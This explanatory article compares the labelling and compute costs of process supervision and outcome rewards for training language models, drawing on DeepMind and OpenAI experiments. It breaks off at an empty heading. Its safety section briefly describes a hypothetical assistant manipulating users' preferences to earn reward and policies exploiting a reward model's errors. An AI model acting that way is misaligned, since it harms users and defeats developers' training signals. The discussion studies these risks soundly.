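# Annotation and compute costs of process supervision versus outcome rewards

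## Process supervision, outcome supervision and the costs to be compared

Language models solve mathematics problems and write programs in steps. To improve a model, developers sample solutions from it, judge them, and train on the judgments. Under outcome supervision, they judge only the final result, such as whether the answer is right or the program passes its tests. Under process supervision, they judge every step, and each judgment is called a step label. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two on a natural-language task, using school arithmetic, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI then used harder mathematics and many more labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

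Step labels carry more information than outcome labels, but they cost more to produce. Experts can write them, a computer can estimate them by sampling large numbers of solutions, or a second model can predict them throughout training. Whether the extra information is worth the cost depends partly on how one calculates that cost.

### What each kind of feedback reveals

Take a small problem. A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 18 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 5. How many bags does the baker fill? A model writes:

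1. 4 × 12 = 48 rolls.
2. 48 − 18 = 20 rolls left.
3. 20 ÷ 5 = 4 bags.

The second line should give 30, and the correct answer is 6. Under outcome supervision, the whole solution gets a single label, "wrong", which covers both the correct first line and the incorrect second line. Under process supervision, the first line is labeled "right" and the second "wrong". The third line's label depends on convention, because the line divides correctly but starts from a wrong number. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake and counted everything from there on as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues supervised only up to the first incorrect step, so on a wrong solution their process labels add only the location of the first error to the outcome label. They argue that this matters most on hard problems, where nearly every solution contains an error and another "wrong" label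 provides little information.

A solution can also reach the right answer through a wrong step. In one example from Uesato and colleagues, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model reached the correct answer, 12, using the false statement that "there are 2 days in a day". Outcome supervision gives full reward to solutions with such trace errors, meaning solutions whose final answer is right but which contain at least one wrong reasoning step.

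### Reward models and best-of-N selection

In outcome supervision, a program often does the grading. The answers in Uesato's arithmetic problems are all whole numbers, so a program can compare the text of each answer with the known one, and for code it can run tests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that automatic checks like these let developers grade large numbers of solutions without anyone reading them. No comparably simple program exists for checking the steps of an ordinary written solution.

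Developers can also train a reward model, a second language model that learns to predict the judge's verdict. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a whole solution is correct. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Lightman and colleagues multiplied a PRM's step probabilities to get the probability that the whole solution is free of error. If a PRM gave the baker's three lines 0.98, 0.05 and 0.60, the solution would score about 0.03. A PRM can score every step in one pass over the finished text, while writing the solution takes a pass for every token (a word or piece of a word), so scoring a solution usually costs far less than writing it.

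A step such as "4 + 12 = 16" can be correct without helping to solve the problem. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) notes that the usual PRM labels record whether a step is correct, which doesn't necessarily show whether the solution is on the right path. A Monte Carlo step reward instead measures how promising a partly finished solution is, by sampling several continuations from it and taking the share that reach the right answer. Lambert also calls a model trained on per-step labels of this kind a PRM.

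The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which samples N solutions to one problem and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. It takes the compute of N solutions per question. It also tests the reward model, because a better one picks a correct solution more often. Lightman and colleagues used it as such a test and never trained the solution-writing model against their reward models. The advantage they found for PRMs is therefore in choosing among finished solutions, and it may or may not hold once a model has been trained on the PRM's scores for hundreds of updates.

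### One reinforcement learning update

In reinforcement learning the judgments change the model that writes the solutions. That model is the policy, and each complete solution sampled from it is a rollout. A widely used algorithm is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the policy writes a group of G rollouts. A program or a reward model gives rollout *i* a reward r_i, and the algorithm turns the group's rewards into advantages:

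$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in the other rollouts. A clipping rule limits the size of each change, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model.

Suppose the policy writes four rollouts for the baker's problem and only one arrives at 6. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a rollout shares its advantage, so the faulty solution above lowers the probability of "4 × 12 = 48" along with that of the bad subtraction. The correct rollout probably contains the same first line and raises its probability again. This process separates good steps from bad ones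 only over enough rollouts. If all four rollouts had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute nothing to the update, though generating it took as much compute as any other group.

The older algorithm PPO commonly needs a value model, a network about as large as the policy that predicts future reward. Yang and colleagues consider the memory and computation it requires substantial. GRPO replaces the value model with a comparison among the rollouts in a group, which requires many rollouts per question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 for each question.

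*DeepSeekMath* also gives a process version. A PRM scores every step of every rollout, the algorithm normalises these scores over the whole group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones. If the baker's three lines had normalised scores of +0.5, −1.5 and −0.5, their tokens would get advantages of −1.5, −2.0 and −0.5. The wrong step gets the largest penalty, but the correct first step also gets a sizeable one because its advantage includes the scores of the later steps. A reward that gives different credit to different parts of one solution is called a dense reward.

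### What has to be paid for, and how often

Five costs enter the comparison. Some fall due once per dataset or per reward model, others at every update.

| Cost | Outcome supervision | Process supervision | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labelling | Known answers or tests for each problem | Experts judge individual steps | Once per dataset |
| Computation to generate labels | Almost none | Continuations from partial solutions | Once per dataset, or at every update |
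| Training the reward model | None with an answer checker, otherwise an ORM | A PRM, unless continuations supply the reward directly | Once, plus any retraining |
| Running the reward model | None with an answer checker | A pass over every rollout | Every update |
| Rollouts | Yes | Yes | Every update |

A one-off cost shrinks per use as training continues, so if the expense saves anything at each update, enough training will recover the cost. A recurring cost does not shrink per use with more training.

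Human labelling can require a large up-front expense to recruit annotators who can judge the reasoning, which led Uesato and colleagues to use a single dataset. The labelling work then grows with the length of the solutions. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) ranks PRMs as far costlier than ORMs, citing averages of 7.1 and 13.4 steps per solution in two step-labelled collections, and concludes that step annotation takes several times the work. This holds if annotators judge every step, but it is less clear if they stop at the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues argue that, without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct already means looking for its first mistake, so the two kinds of label then take a person about the same effort. On that view, most of the gap in labelling cost arises because an answer checker can label outcomes without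 a person.

Developers can sample continuations to score steps either when labelling a dataset or during reinforcement learning. The calculation is the same, but the total compute is very different. A developer who labels a dataset and trains a PRM on it samples the continuations once, while one who needs fresh step scores for each new rollout during reinforcement learning samples them at every update.

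The reward model may need to be retrained during reinforcement learning, because the policy changes as it learns and a reward model fitted to its old solutions may judge the new ones badly. *DeepSeekMath* therefore describes an iterative scheme that builds new training data for the reward model from the current policy's rollouts, mixes in 10% of older data, and trains the reward model further. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, dropped PRMs early in the project, partly because they would have needed a retraining pipeline. Retraining is not always necessary. Uesato and colleagues kept the reward model fixed in some experiments after retraining made no significant difference in preliminary runs, though their runs lasted only five rounds.

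Both methods require rollouts, which use a lot of compute. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training R1-Zero, which used no neural reward model, occupied 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. In a run of that size, a step-scoring procedure that lengthened training by 1% would add about 1,000 GPU-hours. Lambert describes generation as a growing bottleneck for reasoning models, whose answers can run to 10,000 or even 100,000 tokens. Step rewards would save generation compute if they reduced the number of rollouts a policy needs.

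### What an equal budget can mean

A claim that one method beats another "at the same budget" is incomplete without the budget's unit. Researchers can match methods on labelled solutions, step labels, hours of expert time, generated tokens, GPU-hours or training updates, and these units do not convert into one another at a fixed rate.

A thousand solutions of eight steps each yield a thousand outcome labels or up to eight thousand step labels. If a study uses the same number of labelled solutions for both methods, process supervision gets up to eight times as many labels, whereas using the same number of labels gives outcome supervision up to eight times as many solutions. Matching expert hours puts no limit on the number of outcome labels, because an answer checker can produce them without any expert time.

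The choice of compute unit can also reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical case, an outcome reward raises accuracy by 1 percentage point per 100 updates, and a dense reward computed from continuations raises it by 2. Each update uses 100,000 tokens and 1 GPU-minute with the outcome reward, and 500,000 tokens and 1.5 GPU-minutes with the dense reward. The outcome reward therefore uses fewer tokens per point gained (10 million versus 25 million), but the dense reward uses less GPU time (75 GPU-minutes versus 100).

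| Budget for each method | Outcome reward | Dense reward | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 updates | 600 updates, +6 points | 600 updates, +12 points | Dense |
| 60 million tokens | 600 updates, +6 points | 120 updates, +2.4 points | Outcome |
| 10 GPU-hours | 600 updates, +6 points | 400 updates, +8 points | Dense |

Each method is the same in all three rows. A third method, using a PRM trained on expert labels, might come out ahead in every row and still require several hundred hours of expert time that no row includes.

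Token counts and GPU-hours can give different comparisons of two methods because some tokens are used for training and others are only generated and scored. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, trained small models with a Monte Carlo step reward and found that continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. On one model, the same token budget allowed 584 updates with outcome-only GRPO and 50 with the step reward. By the paper's figures, an update with the step reward took about twelve times as many tokens as an outcome-only update but only about four times the GPU time, because continuations are processed in large, efficient batches and never trained on. The step reward did better than outcome-only GRPO at equal updates, but worse at equal tokens and at equal GPU time. *SAPO* (2026), which proposes a way to label steps by machine with less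 compute, uses other units and reports its savings in arithmetic operations and in seconds on one GPU.

The most useful unit for comparing costs is the resource a developer is short of. For a laboratory with a fixed number of GPUs, that is GPU-hours. In a specialised field, it may be the time of the few people able to judge the work. Training updates are the least useful unit because developers aren't charged per update, though they are convenient for plotting training curves.

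### Why the price matters for safety

Some researchers want process supervision for reasons other than accuracy. It selects for reasoning that people can follow, and it may remove an incentive to manipulate users. Uesato and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant trained on its users' overall satisfaction, which could earn more reward by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead evaluate each action by itself, an action earns no extra reward for changing the user's preferences later, so training does not favour the manipulation.

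These benefits have limits. Uesato and colleagues caution that written steps need not represent the reasoning inside the network. A PRM is also a learned model, and a policy can exploit its errors. Zheng and colleagues rate PRMs as easier to game than outcome rewards based on known answers, but their evidence is weak. In one dataset, they found that lengths vary more among steps than among whole solutions, which does not show that any policy exploited this variation.

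An alignment tax is the performance or money that a developer gives up by choosing a safer training method. If a process-supervised model costs $1.3 million to train to the accuracy that outcome supervision reaches for $1 million, the tax is $300,000, which gives a company competing with others a reason to choose outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues warn that any alignment tax may hinder adoption, but they report a negative tax for mathematics, where their process-supervised reward models did better than outcome-supervised ones.

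## What human step labels cost compared with automatically checked answers

### How OpenAI and DeepMind collected step labels

Lightman and colleagues released their step labels as the PRM800K dataset. OpenAI's labellers read solutions by a GPT-4-based model to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A step was positive if it was correct, easy to verify and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct and easy to verify but didn't move the solution forward, and negative otherwise. Labellers could also mark an ambiguous step as neutral, such as a poor suggestion that was technically valid, which let the researchers decide later how to count it. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards a particular method.

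In the first phase, labellers judged several alternative next steps at each step and could write their own if all the candidates were bad. This was slow. The alternatives repeated each other, and labellers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. The phase produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset. In the second phase, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. The baker's solution takes two judgments under that rule because the error is in the second line.

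Before the second phase, each labeller had to label 30 test problems and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. In each of that phase's ten rounds, OpenAI mixed in 10 to 20 quality-control problems, removed labellers whose quality had dropped too far, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes. In total it collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After discarding the quality-control labels and the steps that labellers couldn't complete, it kept about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or about one label for every 1.36 collected.

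DeepMind's earlier collection was far smaller, with 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions after cleaning. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked for the first major mistake, defined as a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. At first they also asked for a corrected version of the step, but the task was hard to specify and they couldn't easily measure agreement on it. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the entry test, which required correct marks on at least three of four solutions. Two people then labelled the same solutions for a fifth of the problems, and 4 of the 21 annotators agreed with their partners less than 75% of the time. Cleaning removed about 20% of the data, nearly all of it from those four.

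These totals represent different amounts of work. A DeepMind annotator made one decision per solution, from which the researchers derived about six labels. OpenAI's labellers marked each step separately until they reached an error. Hours per solution are therefore a better basis for comparing costs than price per label.

Extra labour doesn't always make the labels reliable. On DeepMind's training solutions, which came from problems the model usually got wrong, the remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. On solutions with a correct final answer, they agreed 87% of the time about whether the whole solution was sound. But most of these solutions were sound, so two people who approved almost everything would also agree often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. Annotators therefore agreed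 least about trace errors, which an answer checker cannot detect.

### How the number of judgments grows

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, compare how the work of labelling steps and final results scales. For N problems with n sampled solutions each and m steps per solution, judging every step takes about N × n × m judgments, and judging every final result by hand takes N × n. If each problem has one known answer that a program can compare with the model's, people only have to supply N answers, however many solutions the developer samples.

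Yu and colleagues had 100 solutions to each of 7,473 problems from GSM8K, the school-arithmetic dataset that DeepMind used, and the solutions averaged 4.5 steps. The last step of each solution can be checked against the reference answer, so process supervision needs 2,619,923 judgments, about 350 times the 7,473 needed for outcome supervision. For Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, they counted one outcome judgment per solution rather than one per problem, so the ratio was only four, the average number of steps.

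The ratio of 350 depends heavily on sampling 100 solutions per problem and labelling all of them. GPT-4 labelled the GSM8K steps, so no one paid for 2.6 million human labels. DeepMind labelled three solutions per problem, which gives a ratio of about 11 by the same formula. PRM800K has about six labelled solutions per problem. Stopping at the first mistake reduces the number of judgments further.

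Comparing the methods at equal values of n may also be unfair, because outcome supervision may need a considerably larger dataset, as Yu and colleagues concede. Lightman and colleagues trained their large ORM on 100 solutions per problem, a training set about ten times as large as the PRM's, but an answer checker graded those solutions.

### Documented times and rates of pay

Many of the published labeling times come from test sets, which need cleaner labels than training data does. These times probably overstate how long a training label would take.

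Olympiad mathematics is very slow to label. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) hired 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, to judge 200 solutions by leading models of the time. The solutions averaged 9.3 steps, and each took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review. The longest took up to four hours. Grading and reviewing all 1,860 steps took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. Annotators had the official solutions and could use search engines, mathematical software and language models.

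Labelling time seems to grow more slowly than the number of steps in recorded runs of AI agents. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an expert needed about 14 minutes to label a run of 8 steps and 31 minutes for one of 33, so four times the steps took a little over twice the time. The short runs were automatically generated and the long ones hand-crafted, so length may not be the only reason for the difference. Three experts labelled each of the 289 runs, which took 346 hours in total.

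Checking can cost more than the original labelling. *MAADBench* (2026) reports that, for one set of agent recordings, an annotator spends 35 minutes on each recording and four rounds of verification take 20 minutes each, so verification takes 80 of the 115 minutes. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, each recording costs $38. Another dataset took 84.3 person-hours for 184 recordings, or $9.20 per recording at the same wage.

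Checking step labels is hard to avoid on long tasks. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students in computer science looked for the step that caused an agent to fail. When two of them examined the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. A developer who buys only one label per run on tasks like these may get many unreliable labels.

In medicine, *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the work by having language models insert known types of error into correct reasoning, so that physicians only had to check and correct the proposed labels. Checking 14,982 candidate questions still took 86 physicians, and a second physician checked nearly every record. In a sample that physicians labelled twice, the labels matched on 84.7% of steps. The researchers also dropped 1,600 candidates because a panel of three models didn't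 support the physicians' corrections.

Rates of pay vary even more than times, including within one profession. These examples come from other kinds of expert annotation, but they show what the people who could label steps might charge:

- *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage, paid physicians $200 an hour in the United States and $125 elsewhere.
- *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) hired medical experts through the freelancing site Upwork for $22 to $35 an hour. They needed about 20 minutes to check each medical claim.
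- *ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians $4 per item. At $200 an hour, $4 would buy 72 seconds.
- *KoBLEX* (2025) paid Korean legal experts 100,000 won, about $75, for an estimated two and a half hours of work.

Recruiting annotators also takes time. *Decide less, communicate more* took four weeks to find five annotators, after receiving 117 proposals, testing 19 candidates and interviewing seven.

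### What reliable answers cost

The N reference answers are free only if someone has already written them. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) estimates the cost of having a human expert solve various kinds of problems, which is a reasonable stand-in for the price of an answer. A problem from MATH would take a strong competition-level solver about 12 minutes at $35 to $60 an hour, or $7 to $12. A graduate-level science question would take an expert about 35 minutes at $100 an hour, or $58. Writing the problem and hiring a second solver to catch wrong answers would cost extra.

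When a task has no short answer to check against, experts have to write down what a good result contains. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese set of medical grading cases, allotted 30 minutes for a physician to create each case and 15 minutes for each of two reviewers. The 80 cases cost about 860,000 yen. This work can be reused, and a grader model on one GPU then made about 7,300 judgments an hour. *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests agents on medical records, needed 11 clinicians to verify its task instructions, solution summaries and checkpoints, although specialists had already written the underlying clinical answers.

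For some tasks, people must judge the outcomes. *OSReward* (2026) used three annotators per run to judge reliably whether agents had completed tasks on a computer, and more experienced researchers settled disagreements. The process took roughly 800 hours.

Checking software automatically requires a test suite, and an engineer has to think of the inputs on which a wrong program would fail. If the suite misses them, wrong programs pass and are rewarded. Checkers also reject correct answers often enough that projects should plan for it, as when a text comparison rejects "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2". Lightman and colleagues found that errors in their automatic grading sometimes sent correct solutions to labellers as wrong ones. A faulty checker does more harm during reinforcement learning, since it gives the wrong reward every time the affected problem comes up. Someone must notice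 the odd results, work out whether the model or the checker is at fault, and fix the reference answer or the test.

Process supervision usually has these costs too. OpenAI gave its labellers the final answers and DeepMind gave its labellers full reference solutions, so both needed solved problems before labelling could start.

### A costed example

Suppose a developer wants a dataset the size of PRM800K, with 12,000 problems and 1,085,590 step labels before cleaning. Suppose also that labellers earn $45 an hour, which is within the *Cost-of-Pass* range for competition mathematics, and take 30 seconds per label. The table marks the other assumed figures.

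| Item | Quantity | Time for each | Hours | Cost at $45 an hour (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing problems | 12,000 | 30 minutes (assumed) | 6,000 | $270,000 |
| Solving each problem twice (assumed) | 24,000 | 12 minutes (*Cost-of-Pass* estimate) | 4,800 | $216,000 |
| Repairing faulty answers or checkers | 600, or 5% of problems (assumed) | 30 minutes (assumed) | 300 | $13,500 |
| Labelling steps | 1,085,590 | 30 seconds (assumed) | 9,047 | $407,000 |

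Outcome supervision needs the first three items, which cost about $500,000. Process supervision needs all four, which cost about $907,000, or 1.8 times as much. If the developer can use an existing set of problems with answers, as OpenAI did, it doesn't have to pay for the first two items. Outcome supervision then costs $13,500 and process supervision about $420,000, or 31 times as much. Process supervision adds $407,000 in both cases, but the ratio depends greatly on whether the problems already exist.

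The $407,000 estimate depends on the time per label. It would be $136,000 at 10 seconds and $1.6 million at two minutes. For harder material, labelling 75,000 solutions at the pace of *Hard2Verify* would take about 190,000 hours, or $19 million at an assumed $100 an hour. These figures exclude recruitment, training and labelling company fees.

The roughly 101,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero would cost about $200,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, half as much as the step labels in the example. ddkang's blog post *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that high-quality human data for the later stages of training already costs more than the additional compute. That estimate covers human data in general, including verifiable answers, so it doesn't show that step labels are the expensive part.

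### Choosing which solutions to label

A developer can reduce labelling costs by labelling only the solutions that would improve the PRM most. Labelling an obvious mistake adds little, because the PRM would probably have caught it anyway. DeepMind labelled only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong. OpenAI went further and looked for what Lightman and colleagues call convincing wrong-answer solutions, which have an incorrect final answer but a high score from the current PRM. Since the final answer is wrong, the PRM must have misjudged at least one step, and the labeller's task is to find it. This is a form of active learning, in which a model is used to help choose its own training examples.

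The choice lowered the share of labelled solutions that ended in a correct answer from 85.1% in the first phase of PRM800K to 13.2% in the second. Even so, 74.1% of individual steps in the second phase were correct, because even a wrong solution usually contains many good steps.

Lightman and colleagues estimate that active learning makes labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. Human labels were too expensive for a controlled test, so they used their large PRM as the labeller and trained much smaller reward models on its judgments. To choose solutions for labelling, they trained a small selector model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions to each problem. They filled 80% of the training set with the most convincing wrong-answer solutions and 20% with the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. They then plotted accuracy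 against the amount of labelled data, fitted a line for each method, and compared the slopes.

If the same gain held for people, random selection would have required 2.6 times as many labelled solutions, and the labelling bill in the example would have been about $1.06 million instead of $407,000. The real saving is probably smaller. Convincing solutions are likely to contain subtle mistakes, which may take a person much longer to label than obvious ones but take a model no longer. Generating and scoring 1,000 solutions per problem also uses compute. The gain may also shrink as the dataset grows, since the largest actively selected set, with 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below the trend. Lightman and colleagues suggest that taking 200 of only 1,000 candidates left too little variety.

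In the small-scale experiment, Lightman and colleagues tried retraining the selector as new labels arrived, so that it would keep finding solutions that fooled the latest PRM. Training became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better than those from a fixed selector. But OpenAI had retrained its PRM between all ten rounds of human label collection. The 2.6 figure therefore comes from a simpler procedure than the one that produced most of PRM800K, and whether retraining saved any labelling there is unknown.

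*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) shows that this kind of selection also works with machine labels. But OpenAI's version relies on an answer checker to find the wrong solutions. Without one, a developer can still select solutions that the PRM scores highly, but many of them may be correct, so labellers would spend part of their time confirming the PRM's predictions.

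## What step labels achieve at equal numbers of labelled solutions

The two founding experiments seem to disagree. In 2022, DeepMind found that process and outcome supervision led to almost the same accuracy on school arithmetic. In 2023, OpenAI found that process supervision did clearly better on competition mathematics. Both used models far weaker than current ones, and neither compared the methods at equal cost.

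### School arithmetic

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K in several ways. One policy imitated the dataset's human-written solutions, which is a form of process supervision because it covers every step. Another started with only five worked examples, in its prompt, and then learned from final answers. In each of up to five rounds, it generated 96 solutions to each problem and the researchers trained it on those with the right answer. They trained other policies on the solution that an ORM scored highest, or on solutions built by choosing, at each step, the candidate that a PRM scored highest.

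At test time, each policy again wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers chose the most common answer when they used no reward model. When they used one, they added up its scores for all solutions that shared an answer and chose the answer with the largest total.

| What the policy learned from | How the answer was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
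| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Worked solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Worked solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The ORM and the PRM produced nearly the same final-answer error. The PRM's error was 14.1% and the ORM's was 14.8%, a difference of about nine of the 1,319 test problems. After reinforcement learning, the ORM had the lower error by about three problems. The ORM's advantage was larger when the policies gave a single solution. Training the worked-solutions policy on ORM scores cut its error from 41.1% to 31.2%, compared with 34.4% for PRM scores and 35.0% for final answers.

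The trace errors differ much more. Among solutions with a correct answer, the policy trained only on final answers made a reasoning mistake in 19.8%, or 12.4% when an ORM chose the solution. Every other policy with a reward model had a trace error between 3.4% and 5.5%. These figures are noisy because they come from 200 solutions per policy and the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. For the worked-solutions policy with majority voting, the corresponding figures are 4.8% and 18.0%, so the policy trained only on final answers did worse under either rule. The difference between 3.5% with the PRM and 4.4% with the ORM is about two solutions in 200, which is too small to be meaningful.

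One policy had a trace error of only 5.5% although it never trained on worked solutions or human step labels. It learned from ORM scores, and the ORM seems to have learned to check steps from outcome labels. On a set of human-labelled solutions, the ORM's predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time but the outcome labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer internally.

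Yu and colleagues give a mathematical reason why outcome labels can carry information about steps. If a model is trained to score every partial solution using only the final result, the score that minimises its squared error is the share of training solutions with the same beginning that ended correctly. If ten solutions to the baker's problem begin with "4 × 12 = 48" and seven of them reach 6, the best score after that line is 0.7. If three of the ten continue with "48 − 18 = 20" and all fail, the best score after that second line is 0. Real solutions rarely share exact wording, so the model has to generalise between similar ones. The model is also trained to predict which steps tend to succeed, and this is a good guide to which steps are correct only if wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues expect this to be truer of mathematics than of other fields.

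### Why both sides claim to need fewer labels

Uesato and colleagues call outcome supervision label-efficient. Lightman and colleagues, describing the same experiment, write that process supervision got similar results with less data. Both statements are accurate because the two groups count different things.

Uesato and colleagues compared ways to train the policy. The policy trained on final answers, which take 1 to 4 tokens per question, had a final-answer error of 23.5%. The policy trained on worked solutions, which take hundreds of tokens, had an error of 22.3%. Lightman and colleagues compared reward models. Their PRM used 1,560 annotated solutions, while the ORM used 96 samples for each of about 7,100 training problems, or roughly 680,000 solutions, which is about 440 times as many. But a program graded the ORM's solutions against existing answers, while people had to read every one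 of the PRM's.

Because the step-labelled dataset was so small, Uesato and colleagues started the PRM from the trained ORM's parameters and adjusted it with a low learning rate. The PRM therefore benefited from all 680,000 outcome labels as well as the step labels on 1,560 solutions. Adding the step labels reduced final-answer error by 0.7 percentage points, but the experiment doesn't show that 1,560 step-labelled solutions can replace 680,000 outcome-labelled ones.

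Starting PRM training from an ORM may reduce the number of step labels needed. *Athena* (2025), which trains PRMs for problems that combine images and text, reports that this improves the PRM. It treats training on cheap outcome labels as a kind of pretraining, and training on a smaller set of high-quality step labels as fine-tuning.

### Competition mathematics

Lightman and colleagues trained their large reward models from GPT-4 and tested them on 500 held-out MATH problems. A fixed model generated 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked one. The PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, while the ORM did only slightly better than majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions and appeared at every level of difficulty. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse with more solutions, because a larger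 pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scored above the correct ones.

The PRM also did better on recent examination questions, which had appeared too late to be in the models' pretraining data. Each method chose among 100 solutions:

| Exam | Problems | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
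| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The ORM did worse than counting votes on the three AP exams, so its overall lead over voting came entirely from the AMC competition problems.

These comparisons aren't controlled, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM had about ten times as many, drawn at random, while most of the PRM's were convincing solutions with wrong answers. An ORM trained only on the PRM's solutions would have seen too few correct ones. Lightman and colleagues also trained an ORM on a mixture of PRM800K and random solutions, but it did no better.

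They therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the training solutions were identical. A small model wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and the researchers labelled each set in three ways:

- **Steps judged by the large PRM.** A step counted as wrong if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative, and the labels stopped at the first wrong step.
- **Outcomes judged by the large PRM.** A solution counted as correct only if every step passed the same test.
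- **Outcomes judged by checking the final answer.**

The earlier face-mask solution reaches the right answer through a false step, so an answer check marks it correct. If the large PRM detects the mistake, its outcome label is "wrong", and its step labels also show where the mistake is.

Reward models trained on step labels were the best at choosing among 500 solutions at every dataset size. Those trained on outcome labels from the large PRM came second, and those trained on answer checks came last. Answer checks did worse than the PRM's outcome labels because they reward solutions that are right by luck. The large PRM produced both the step labels and the outcome labels, so the gap between those two shows the value of knowing where the error is.

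The experiment has two limits. The judge was a model, and its labels are probably more consistent than human annotators' labels. The result may therefore overstate what the same number of human labels would achieve. Also, as in the large experiment, the reward models were used only to choose among finished solutions. Uesato and colleagues also used their reward models to train policies, and found no advantage for the PRM in final answers.

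### What was equal and what wasn't

The small experiment matched the number of labelled solutions. It also roughly matched cost, but only if the problems have no answer key, because a person then needs about as much effort to label an outcome as to label the steps. In that case, the right baseline is the large PRM's outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues consider this baseline more relevant because they think MATH contains unusually many solutions that are right by luck.

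When an answer key exists, the appropriate baseline for step labels is checking final answers against it, and equal numbers of solutions no longer mean equal spending. In the costed example above, step labels cost $407,000 for about 101,600 solutions, or $4 per solution. If a GPU costs $2 an hour and generates 1,000 solutions in that time, $4 buys 2,000 new solutions, which a program can grade for almost nothing. The full $407,000 would buy about 17,000 graded solutions to each of the 12,000 problems, far more than anyone is likely to train on.

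A fair comparison at equal cost would therefore give the ORM as much data as it can use. The large OpenAI experiment partly did this by giving the ORM ten times as many solutions, and the ORM still lost. But the same money would have bought many times more than that, and the experiment doesn't show how much a hundred times as many solutions would have helped.

A later result suggests that extra outcome data helps, but slowly. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained reward models from the same 4-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data. One established method, ImplicitPRM, derives step scores from outcome labels. When used to choose among eight solutions, it averaged 66.5% on five mathematics benchmarks after training on 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions and 68.8% after training on 197,000. Majority voting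 scored 67.8%, and a PRM trained on Monte Carlo step labels scored 69.2%. About sixty times more outcome data thus brought ImplicitPRM close to the Monte Carlo PRM in choosing solutions, but it remained much worse at finding errors. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none, the ImplicitPRM trained on more data scored 41.5 out of 100 and the Monte Carlo PRM 61.7.

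### The reconciliation and the alignment tax

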